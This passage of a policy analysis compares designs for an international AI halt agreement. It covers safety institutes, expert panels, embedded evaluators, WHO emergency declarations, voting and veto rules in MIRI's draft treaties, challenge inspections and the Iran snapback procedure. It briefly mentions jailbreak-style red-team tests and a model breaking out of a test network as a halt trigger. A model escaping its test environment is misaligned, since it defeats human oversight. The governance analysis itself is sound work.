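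The network also lacks China, one of the two states it would need. Scholefield and colleagues found no official Chinese institute, only five organisations that between them did similar work. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum for diplomats and AI laboratories, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, and says the network is managed from Britain. His list omits the United States, which hosted the network's first meeting in 2024.

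Two of the paper's recommendations would reduce these defects. The first is to let an international institution carry out inspections, which would reduce suspicion between states. The second is joint testing, as the British and American institutes did in 2024 with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two institutes that test the same model and publish separate results can catch each other's errors. Those two institutes belonged to close allies, though, and *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that China cannot accept rules that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes.

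Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give their institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis, with trigger conditions defined in advance and democratic control over how the powers are used. This plan is sensible within one country, because an institute that answers to its own parliament has a good claim to stop a dangerous model at home. But the same loyalty makes it a biased judge of a foreign model.

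### Councils of experts

A second group of proposals gives the judgement to scientists instead of officials. Finke considers a council of AI safety experts, appointed by the signatories, that would have to approve any relaxation of the limits on AI. He discusses ending restrictions, but a council that started them would face the same difficulties.

His first version of the council would predict the likelihood of catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. He expects governments to reject such a judgement for reasons that have little to do with bias. A government might care more about mass unemployment than about rogue AI, or be more willing to take risks than the experts are. Either way, it would feel that the council had taken over a decision that belonged to the government, and it would be less likely to sign the agreement.

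The alternative is to ask the council a much narrower question. Finke discusses one candidate, based on a test in which paid attackers tried to make a model produce harmful output on ten set tasks. No attacker succeeded on all ten in about 3,000 hours of work, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Almost anyone competent can check a result like that, whatever they think of AI, so the members' opinions matter less. But the signatories have to agree beforehand that this is the test that counts, and Finke does not claim that any single test of this kind would be enough.

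He gives experts a modest role. A new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and the parties would have to accept them, because he thinks a body that decided alone might be too lax or too strict. He also warns that companies with money at stake would work hard to meet a condition whatever its purpose, while others might try to keep the limits in place after they stopped being useful. Both groups would presumably lobby the council too.

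The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 expert members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The appointment rules are good. The Secretary-General proposes a list after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest and keep the disclosure up to date. The resolution has no procedure for removing members. Funding is less secure because the panel depends on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. Companies may also contribute, and the UN must publish the voluntary contributions.

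The Panel's mandate rules it out as the deciding body for a halt. It produces one summary report a year from existing research, and the report has to be "non-prescriptive" and leave out military uses. The resolution gives the Panel no right to enter a laboratory or test a model. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the members included only findings with broad scientific consensus in their first report, published in July 2026. That rule suits a reference work, but in an emergency it would keep the Panel from reporting a new danger, because the first evidence of one is nearly always disputed.

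The Panel's short history also shows that good rules can do little against a state that doesn't want to be judged. The Assembly adopted the rules without a vote in August 2025. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States demanded a vote and lost it 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American representative called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. She also complained that the selection was not transparent and said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reported. The UN had picked the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three of its own offices and agencies.

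The cap on nationality allows the United States two of the Panel's 40 members, or 5%, although the country has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI clusters, according to the Panel's own report. Most members come from countries with no frontier developer to protect, which helps impartiality. But an American negotiator could object in good faith that these countries would lose nothing from a halt and might welcome one.

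Ukraine abstained because, by its account, the expert Russia had nominated helped manage a leading state-owned bank and had close links with other Russian institutions. Members must disclose such links to the UN, but the resolution does not define which links disqualify a candidate. Britain asked the members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreements, and to publish the procedure. An agreement on halts should include both the grounds for disqualification and this procedure in its text before anyone is appointed.

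### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Private evaluators do best on the question where the UN panel is weakest, because they test models themselves. METR, for example, has examined many frontier models before or shortly after release. It has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Its weakness is that developers give it access voluntarily. A company that disliked a report could offer less access next time, and METR would have no right to demand more.

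In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Evaluators working inside a company can watch a training run as it happens and notice what the company prefers to leave out of a report. This gives them much more information but does not yet make them more independent. Their independence depends on terms that a pledge leaves open: who chooses them, who pays them, whether the company can remove them, and whether they can publish or alert a government without permission. People who share an office with engineers for months also tend to adopt the engineers' views.

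*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides unusually direct evidence on the effect of payment, from a two-year pollution control experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors kept reporting emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors falsely reported compliance far less often, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show how much the money alone mattered. But an AI agreement could copy all of these changes quite cheaply, by paying evaluators from a common fund raised through a levy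 on developers and assigning them to companies by lot.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for accredited private auditors to compete for business. The competition is supposed to encourage better methods, but if developers choose the auditor, they may pick the most lenient one. Another suggestion in the same review is to leave routine, low-risk tests to private firms and have public auditors with security clearance handle the critical ones. This would protect secrets, but it would leave a government in control of the tests that could justify a halt.

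### The European alert

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing in force to a working halt clause with a separate expert body. It has a warning mechanism, a deciding authority and a power to take a model off the market, though only within the EU.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, a scientific panel of independent experts may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, a department of the Commission. The panel may do so if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the EU AI Act's strictest class. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The AI Office may then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and ask for measures.

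Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any resulting promises binding. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since August 2026. A request to reduce a risk requires a "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation, but a request to withdraw the model only has to be "necessary and appropriate", which on its face is a looser test for a harsher measure. Both measures govern what developers may offer to European customers, so neither stops a training run in Texas or Guizhou.

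The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel and gives the Commission most of the control over the panel.

The European Commission appoints up to 60 experts to the EU AI Act's scientific panel for two-year terms. It can dismiss them only if they no longer meet the conditions on independence or confidentiality. This protects experts during their term, but the Commission can still decline to renew them. Every EU member state should have at least one national on the panel, and none may have more than three. Experts from outside the EU and its close partners can fill at most a fifth of the seats, or 12 of 60. During their term, experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, but the rule doesn't cover earlier or later jobs. Experts must also declare their interests, and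 the declarations are public.

The Commission pays experts for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Experts may also prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no fee for that, so they are not paid for the work most likely to displease the Commission.

The panel is weakest in its access to information. To get a company's confidential documents, an appointed rapporteur needs the backing of a third of the members, which is 20 in a full panel of 60. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the Commission asks the company for the documents, and only the rapporteur and the contributors (normally two) may see the reply. Issuing an alert takes a simple majority of all members, or 31 of 60, so most of those voting for an alert would not have seen the documents.

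The AI Office has two weeks to act on an alert or close it, starting only when it considers the alert complete. It must give the panel reasons for refusing a request for documents, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert. A treaty could easily add that requirement and should, since outsiders have trouble detecting a halt that was withheld by closing an alert without explanation.

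The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). That overview, from July, mentions no alert, and none appears to have become public since. An unpublished alert is possible, because the regulation doesn't name alerts among the documents that the secretariat must publish. The European system shows what governments will agree to put in writing, but it has no record yet of experts defying the Commission or of the Commission ignoring experts.

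The panel's dependence on the Commission may not matter much inside the EU, because the Commission is a public authority, companies can challenge its decisions in court, and the experts' role is to advise it. The same design would fail between rivals. If the United States ran the secretariat, chose the experts and controlled their access to documents, China would not regard their alerts as neutral, nor would the United States if China were in control.

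### The World Health Organization's emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO) has declared emergencies under a written definition, with the advice of outside experts, since 2009. Its declarations lead to non-binding recommendations, not halts. But they can cost the affected country a lot in lost trade and tourism, so governments have had good reason to pressure the people involved.

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that almost every state has joined, define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that constitutes a risk to other states through the international spread of disease and potentially requires a coordinated international response. The first step belongs to the state where the event happens. Annex 2 of the Regulations gives it four questions:

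1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A state that answers yes to two of the questions must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox and new types of human influenza, are always notifiable. WHO's Director-General then calls an Emergency Committee, hears its advice and decides. The Director-General picks the members from a roster of experts, and at least one should be a nominee of the affected state. That state may present its views but cannot postpone the meeting or veto the result.

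The arrangement is mixed on the five questions. The member states elect the Director-General, which spreads the power of appointment widely. In 2020 their fixed dues covered less than a fifth of the budget, and the rest came from voluntary contributions, often for purposes the donor chose. WHO has no right to enter a country to investigate, so the state with the most to lose supplies the early facts. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, WHO kept the names of all committee members except the chair secret to shield them from pressure. Journalists then reported that some scientists who had advised WHO on influenza had ties to drug companies. An official review found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy and the handling of conflicts of interest. The secrecy had protected the members' independence but made it impossible for anyone to check their impartiality, and WHO now publishes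 the names.

The WHO committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly. Some members thought it too early to declare an emergency, given that the only choices were yes and no, and the committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited until 30 January to declare the emergency, after the committee had met again and agreed. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. We can't know how much Chinese pressure contributed to the week's delay. The members were working largely from Chinese information, and honest people could have interpreted it either way.

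Tedros declared mpox an emergency in 2022 despite a divided committee, though he had made no declaration when the committee was divided in 2020, under the same definition. The committee advised against a declaration in June 2022. In July, nine members were against and six in favour, by his own count, and on 23 July he became the first Director-General to declare an emergency without the committee's support. He may well have learned from the 2020 case. He could also overrule the experts openly because the text gave him the decision and the committee only an advisory role, and because he explained his reasons in public. An AI agreement might use the same arrangement, provided that both superpowers can accept the person who makes the final decision.

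The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows a different problem. The committee declined to recommend a declaration three times between October 2018 and June 2019, the last time after the disease had crossed into Uganda. Its acting chair explained in June that there was little to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose, since other countries might close their borders. That is a serious policy argument, but the definition concerns the event, not the usefulness of declaring it. The experts had been asked to find facts, and they were weighing consequences without quite admitting it. Testers who know that a bad result will shut down a laboratory will be tempted to do the same.

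*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) examined 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks, from influenza in 2009 to COVID-19. It recorded which parts of the definition of a public health emergency of international concern (extraordinary event, risk of international spread, need for a coordinated response) each statement cited, and how the committee explained its conclusion. It found the interpretations often vague and inconsistent, and many statements didn't make clear which criteria the outbreak had met. Many of the statements come from a single committee, on polio, which has met every few months since 2014. The study also covers only what the committees published, and members may have reasoned more carefully in private, but a state deciding whether to trust the result has only the published reasons to judge by.

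Mark Eccleston-Turner and Clare Wenham reach a similar conclusion in *Declaring a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2021), which compares declared emergencies with outbreaks that WHO left undeclared. They argue that political considerations outside the treaty's criteria have shaped the decisions. Their interpretation of cases follows a less fixed method than the count by Mullen and colleagues, and in any one case it is hard to separate politics from reasonable caution.

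Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011) invited the responsible offices in 193 countries to apply Annex 2's four questions to ten invented events, and compared their answers with those of an expert panel. About three quarters of the offices replied. On the five events that the panel thought notifiable, a median of 82% of the offices agreed with it. On the other five, the median was 51%, about what guessing would achieve. The offices had no stake in the invented events, so the disagreement can be explained by vague words like "serious" and "significant", but not by bias. A neutral body that has to answer a vague question will still treat similar cases differently, and outsiders won't be able to tell its inconsistency from favouritism.

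Governments amended the Regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. They added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action. The disease must also be spreading widely across several states, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing each of these things. Including high risk allows WHO to act before the damage is done, which an AI trigger would need as well. But the committee of January 2020 had wanted a level below the existing emergency, for cases where the evidence was still thin, and the amendments put the new level above it. The United States rejected the amendments, and it left WHO in January 2026.

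### Whether anyone is neutral about AI

One objection to all of these designs is that the people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them mostly work for the companies that build them, used to work there, hold shares in them, or hope for a job there. Many of the rest have spent years warning that AI could kill everyone, or calling such warnings nonsense. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, is one of the field's best-known researchers and one of its most prominent voices on catastrophic risk. An outsider without such ties or public positions would be easier to accept but might not understand the evidence.

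The objection is partly mistaken, because a person can have strong opinions about AI without having a stake in a particular halt. A scientist who thinks AI is very dangerous has no obvious reason to be harder on a Chinese model than on an American one, and a halt agreement needs even-handedness between countries most. Strong opinions do affect how often the scientist would vote for a halt. This matters a good deal when the body must decide whether a risk is "unacceptable", but much less when it must decide whether a model broke out of a test network.

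Financial ties are more serious. Cooling-off periods, compulsory sale of shares and a duty to stand aside in certain cases would remove some of them, at the price of a smaller pool of candidates. More members won't necessarily help. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation of ρ with each other, the panel's average is only as reliable as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

experts whose errors are unrelated. With 60 members and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about nine. With a correlation of 0.5, which is not absurd if most of them learned the trade at the same three or four companies, it comes to two. And a bias that they all share doesn't shrink at all, however many of them there are.

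Another approach is to balance partial members rather than look for neutral ones. Iran and the United States set up the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in 1981, after the hostage crisis, with three Iranian members, three American ones and three from other countries. It has settled thousands of claims between the two hostile states, even though two of the Iranian judges physically attacked a Swedish colleague in 1984 and Iran eventually replaced them. But the tribunal had years to decide financial claims after a crisis. An AI panel would have days to decide something that both governments might consider vital, and its neutral members would have to be able to follow a technical argument between the other two groups without relying on either.

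Those members would be hard to find at present. According to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, the UN panel's report warns that many countries lack the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems on their own, and it calls the institutions for independent assessment of capabilities and risks "embryonic". People gain this expertise by working with the models, so an agreement would have to pay people from countries without frontier developers to do that for several years before they were needed. Until then, the objection applies to any body that must judge whether a risk is worth running. It is much weaker against a mixed team that repeats a published test and reports the score, preferably without the graders knowing whose model produced the answers.

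## Voting rules, vetoes and defaults

Even when testers report a score honestly, a council may have to vote on how to respond. The outcome depends on how many votes a halt needs and on the default rule, which determines what happens if members can't decide. Two agreements with the same trigger condition could therefore lead to halts at very different rates.

### Five members and an alarm

Suppose, with invented figures, that a council has five members. Each recognises a real emergency with probability 0.8 and mistakes a harmless situation for an emergency with probability 0.1, and they judge independently. If a halt needs at least k of n votes, its probability is

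Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n,

where p is the chance that one member votes for the halt and C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i members out of n.

| Votes needed, out of five | Halt in a real emergency | Halt in a false one | Halt in a real one if one member always votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 33% | 0.001% | 0% |
| Four | 74% | 0.05% | 41% |
| Three | 94% | 0.9% | 82% |
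| Two | 99% | 8% | 97% |
| One | 99.97% | 41% | 99.8% |

If a halt requires a unanimous vote, the council orders almost no false halts but misses two-thirds of real emergencies, because one mistaken member can block a halt. This happens even though every member is fairly competent and wants to act. If any single member can order a halt, the council misses almost no real emergencies but stops 41% of harmless runs.

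The right number of votes depends on how rare real emergencies are. Suppose two alarms in 100 are real. Requiring one vote instead of three would then add about 39 false halts and only 0.12 justified ones, so it makes sense only if missing an emergency is about 340 times as bad as a false halt. Someone who thinks a missed emergency could kill everyone would accept that trade-off. But the calculation omits that governments would soon stop obeying a council that halted two in five harmless runs.

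In the last column, one member always votes no because the danger lies in its own laboratory. A council that requires unanimity then never orders a halt, while one that requires three votes of five still does so in 82% of real emergencies. That figure falls to 51% if one ally also always votes no, and to zero if two allies do. Barring members from voting in their own case makes no difference if a halt still needs three votes, because a missing vote has the same effect as a no. It helps under unanimity, where the other four members would all vote for a halt in 41% of real emergencies.

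Members of a real council would not judge fully independently, because they read the same report from the same fact-finder. If the testers missed something, every member misses it. If this leads members to share a single view in half of all cases, and they judge separately in the other half, the three-vote council halts in 87% of real emergencies instead of 94%, and in 5.4% of false ones instead of 0.9%. If members always shared one view, every voting rule would give the same result, and only the quality of the fact-finder would matter. Members also talk to each other before voting, which can spread either the truth or a mistake, and allies tend to vote together whatever they believe.

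### Undecided members

A default rule matters when members abstain, are absent or run out of time. Suppose two of the five members want a halt, one opposes it and two are undecided. If a halt needs three votes to start, there is no halt. If it starts automatically and needs three votes to stop, it continues. If all five members voted yes or no, the two rules would give the same result.

Members will often be undecided in an AI emergency, because the evidence will be new and technical and governments will want more time. Diplomats without instructions from home usually abstain, so drafters who choose the default outcome are in effect deciding how to count those members.

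### Two vetoes in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft agreement requires consensus between the Executive Council's two initial members, the United States and China, for all "proactive" decisions. If they disagree, the proposal fails. The Council appoints and can recall the Director-General, sets the budget, approves inspections of suspected sites, and decides whether a country has broken the agreement. Each member also has a veto over the Coalition Technical Body. The Council can add members, but each new member would also have a veto.

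The default depends on when the disagreement arises. Before a monitored training run starts, either the American or the Chinese inspectors may refuse approval or demand changes, so the run cannot start if they disagree. Once the run is under way, only the Technical Body can order a pause, and either government can cancel the pause, so training continues if the governments disagree. A government that dislikes a rival's project therefore has a strong reason to object before the run starts, when there is not yet any evidence of danger.

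The rule on approval also covers countries that have no veto. A French university that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP would need both signatures. Article IV names some grounds for refusal, such as not giving the Technical Body's staff enough access to the data, or using techniques that aren't on the approved list. But it doesn't limit inspectors to those grounds or set a deadline for their answer. The United States and China can retaliate if one refuses the other for commercial reasons, but France can't. Its remedy is to raise a dispute with the Council, where the country that refused has a veto.

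Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement mainly as realistic. They argue that no agreement would work without the United States and China, and that other powerful states will join only if membership suits their security and economic interests. Fewer decision-makers can also change the rules faster as the technology changes. The Technical Body can act quickly, including through a thirty-day emergency power over the limits, because its decisions need no prior vote and stand unless vetoed. The paired inspectors and the separate American and Chinese verification efforts are meant to assure each side of the other's compliance with the least loss of autonomy.

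Because amendments need consensus, neither government can loosen the limits on its own when it comes under short-term pressure. This is an advantage of a veto in an agreement whose standing rule is a ban. If the governments deadlock over raising the training ceiling, it stays where it is, which is what somebody worried about superintelligence would want. But a deadlock over whether to halt a dangerous run that inspectors have already approved would let the run go ahead.

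That second kind of deadlock is also the more likely one, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese. The draft's emergency pause falls in the top row of the table for the five-member example, where a single interested member reduces the chance of a halt to zero. MIRI's summary describes the Council as a possible neutral arbitrator. It could be neutral in a dispute between Brazil and India, for example, but in a dispute over an American laboratory, the United States would be both the accused and one of the two arbitrators.

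### The earlier version with an agency

Some weeks before the paper, MIRI published a different draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft would let an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) order a pause on the same vague trigger. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) each have a seat on the ISIA's 15-member Executive Council. All the parties together elect the other ten members for two-year terms, with seats spread across the world's regions.

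Each member has one vote and nobody has a veto. A majority decides most questions, including inspections of suspected sites, but appointing or recalling the Director-General takes a two-thirds majority. On the figures above, a majority of 15 independent members would recognise a real emergency 99.6% of the time. Even if five always voted no, the other ten would supply the eight votes needed in 68% of cases.

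The draft gives the power to order a pause to "the ISIA" without specifying whether that means the Council or the agency's technical staff, so it isn't clear whether the Council's 15 members would ever vote on one. Presumably it means the staff, who do the monitoring, with the Council supervising them. A majority of the Council could then overrule a pause, but the country with the dangerous laboratory would need seven other members to vote with it.

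Small states and middle powers would probably prefer this version, because the United States and China would each have one vote in 15 and most of the other 13 members would lose little from a halt in either country. The default for new training runs would suit the United States and China better, since *If Anyone Builds It* treats a run as approved if the agency does not respond. A slow or underfunded agency would therefore let runs proceed, whereas slow inspections under the later draft would block them.

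The draft also contains less visible vetoes. Amendments to the main text need every party's acceptance. If the Council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions, and the commentary on *Article XI* on the book's website suggests taking such recommendations to the UN Security Council to give them force. The United States or China could veto them there, so either could lose the vote in the agency and still block enforcement, at least until another state resorted to the draft's "Protective Actions".

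### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site where one state suspects a hidden violation. It matters for an emergency halt because the fact-finder may have no other way into an undeclared data centre. Both MIRI drafts require the host country to grant access within 24 hours and allow up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. Both cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model.

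Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member state may request a challenge inspection of any site in another. Unusually, the inspection goes ahead by default. The Executive Council can stop it only if three quarters of its 41 members vote within 12 hours to do so because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision, and the accused has no right to refuse the inspection.

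Scher and colleagues quote the Convention's right to request an inspection, but their draft requires the Council to approve the request by consensus, which almost reverses the procedure they took as a model. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which isn't in force, falls somewhere between the two.

| Agreement | What an inspection needs | Fewest council members who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
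| Chemical Weapons Convention | No vote, unless three quarters of 41 object | 31 |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | 30 votes of 51 | 22 |
| Book version of MIRI's draft | A majority of 15 | 8 |
| Scher and colleagues | Consensus of two | 1 |

Under the last rule, inspectors could visit an American or Chinese site only if its own government agreed, although the two governments could jointly send inspectors anywhere else. Both drafts also require the inspected state to approve the team's members. The Convention avoids this second veto by having states object to names on a general list in advance. Once a state has accepted an inspector, it can't reject that person when an inspection is announced. The MIRI drafts mention lists of approved inspectors, so a small addition to the text would remove the second veto.

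No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the rules make it easy to start one. The United States has repeatedly accused Russia and Iran of violations in its annual reports. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain blamed Russia, asked it for an explanation and had the Convention's inspectors analyse samples in England, but did not ask them to search a Russian site.

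Several explanations are plausible, and probably all contribute. A government that names a site may reveal how it learned about it. The accused state can spend up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive settling the terms of access, and it may cover equipment or restrict rooms to protect secrets. If it is guilty, this gives it time to remove evidence. An inspection that finds nothing then embarrasses the accuser and makes the accused look innocent. The accused may also respond by demanding an inspection of its accuser. Governments have had less confrontational options, such as private consultations and, in Syria, a special fact-finding mission. Each year without a challenge inspection has also made the first one seem a more serious step.

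The procedure may have deterred cheating without being used, but there is no good way to check. The history suggests that a lenient voting rule can't make up for the political risk of making an accusation. An AI agreement could reduce that risk by letting the technical staff start an inspection when the monitoring data meet a published test, so that no government has to make the accusation itself.

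AI also makes the time limit harder to set. A chemical plant leaves residues and a thousand chips are hard to move, but a laboratory can erase a model in much less than 24 hours. The drafts allow officials to watch the site and search vehicles during the wait, but neither measure would stop someone from deleting a file.

### The veto in the Security Council

The best-known veto belongs to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A binding decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, with none of the five voting against. Procedural questions, such as the agenda, also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed. Article 27 of the UN Charter, quoted in Wikipedia's *United Nations Security Council veto power*, requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only from certain decisions on peaceful settlement, so a permanent member can block sanctions against itself.

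The UN's founders knew that vetoes could cause gridlock, as they had in its predecessor, the League of Nations, where any Council member could block action. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, smaller states attacked the plan to keep this power for five countries. The American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026).

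Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, counts 320 vetoes on 264 drafts up to the end of 2025. Russia, including the Soviet Union, cast 155 of them, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 21 and France 18. Many of these vetoes protected an ally rather than the country that cast them. The United States has most often used its veto on behalf of Israel, and Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011. The count leaves out drafts that nobody put to a vote because a veto was certain.

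When the Security Council is deadlocked, the UN General Assembly can take up the matter, but it can only recommend measures. Since 2022 it has also met to discuss each veto. An AI agreement could easily require members to explain their vetoes in public, as the UN does, although this practice hasn't obviously made vetoes rarer there.

### The reversed veto on Iran

In 2015 diplomats found a way to turn the veto round. Iran had agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran cheated, without having to win over Russia and China. Security Council Resolution 2231, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), therefore contains a procedure usually known as snapback:

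1. A state that takes part in the nuclear deal notifies the Council of something it believes to be "significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. Any Council member may propose a resolution to *keep* the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. If it doesn't adopt the resolution, the provisions of six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day.
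5. If the state that complained reports before then that the problem has been resolved, the sanctions stay lifted.

The Council votes on whether to continue the relief, and any permanent member can veto its continuation. Britain, France or the United States could therefore each restore the sanctions alone, and a Russian or Chinese veto would only help them do so. The trigger condition is a broad standard, and the complaining state judges for itself whether Iran has met it. The Council promised to consider the views of the states involved and of an advisory board, but the procedure does not depend on those views.

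The United States, which had left the nuclear deal in May 2018, was the first to try to restore the sanctions, notifying the Council of Iranian violations on 20 August 2020. It argued that it was still entitled to do so because the resolution names it as a participant. Nearly all the other members, including Britain and France, answered that it was no longer a participant because it had left the deal. The Council's presidents that August and September, from Indonesia and Niger, declined to put forward a draft resolution. The United States declared in September that the sanctions were back, but other governments carried on as before, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

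The drafters had planned carefully for a Russian veto but not for a dispute over who may start the procedure. Nobody could settle that dispute, because neither side could be sure of winning the votes needed for a Council ruling. An AI agreement with a reversed default should specify whether a state that has suspended its participation, or is breaking the rules, can still start the procedure.

Britain, France and Germany, which had not left the deal, made the second attempt to restore UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September South Korea, as Security Council president, submitted the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Mishra (2025) reported for UN News that Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension and lost by the same margin, according to Scoop's *UN Security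 Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned on 28 September, Greenwich time.

The September draft fell five votes short of the required nine, so the Europeans did not need to veto it. They still depended on the rule that sanctions would return by default. The draft's nine opponents had exactly enough votes to pass an ordinary resolution imposing sanctions, but Russia and China would presumably have vetoed it.

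Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, and the power to restore the sanctions would end with it. With seven weeks left, the Europeans had to use the power or lose it, whatever they thought of the chances for further talks. A halt power with an expiry date would force governments into the same choice.

Russia and China have refused to accept the result. According to United Nations transcripts of a Council meeting in 2026, China argued that the Council had never agreed that the Europeans were entitled to use the procedure, and that the resolution had expired on schedule. Russia argued at the same meeting that the committee overseeing the sanctions had ceased to exist in 2015 and that nobody had decided to bring it back. Britain replied, also in a United Nations transcript, that the procedure ended on 28 September and that all six resolutions are in force. On the text alone Britain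 has the better case, because the restoration was automatic and the resolution cancels its own expiry if the old provisions have come back. Russia and China are really objecting to the notification, which would have had no effect if it was invalid.

On 12 March 2026 Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee. Reuters' *US and allies clash with Russia and China over Iran nuclear program* (2026) reports that they lost by 11 votes to two, with two abstentions. The agenda is a procedural question, so no veto applied. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia said that it and China had blocked the Council's programme of work for that month and had opposed an agreement on the committee's report. Sanctions committees work by consensus, so the two countries could obstruct the committee that supervises the sanctions, even though the reversed veto had denied them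 that power in the main vote. The United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)* records that Russia's representative called the UN secretariat's position unlawful.

Since 1995, World Trade Organization members have adopted a panel's ruling automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. This stopped losing governments from blocking rulings against them. But appointing appeal judges still required consensus, and the United States blocked appointments until no judges were left. Its own appeals over the steel tariffs are on hold as a result. Drafters who reverse one default have to look for every other point at which a single government can still refuse, such as staff, budgets and committee reports.

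A reversed veto would work less well for AI in one important respect, because the likely targets would be the United States and China themselves. Russia and China accepted the procedure in 2015 when its target was Iran. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would each be giving the other the power to stop its laboratories after thirty days by making a complaint. They might accept that as mutual deterrence, much like holding keys to each other's chips. But whichever received an order would have to carry it out itself. Many governments could enforce sanctions on Iran even though Russia and China would not, but no other government can switch off a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia without attacking it.

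### Whether great powers need a veto

The usual argument for a great-power veto is that the great powers will not join without one. In a 1945 statement quoted by Security Council Report, the four governments sponsoring the conference that founded the UN said that the permanent members could not be expected to accept a duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". The argument is at least as strong for AI, because so few countries matter. A halt agreement that the United States refused to sign would cover almost none of the models it was written for.

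A veto may also prevent an organisation from issuing orders it can't enforce. If 13 members of a council order China to stop a training run and China ignores them, they have to choose between backing down and escalating. Diplomats often prefer consensus for this reason, even when they could vote. Review conferences of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty can vote under their rules, but most states have thought a result without consensus would be politically weak, according to *The application of consensus* (2026), a disarmament blog.

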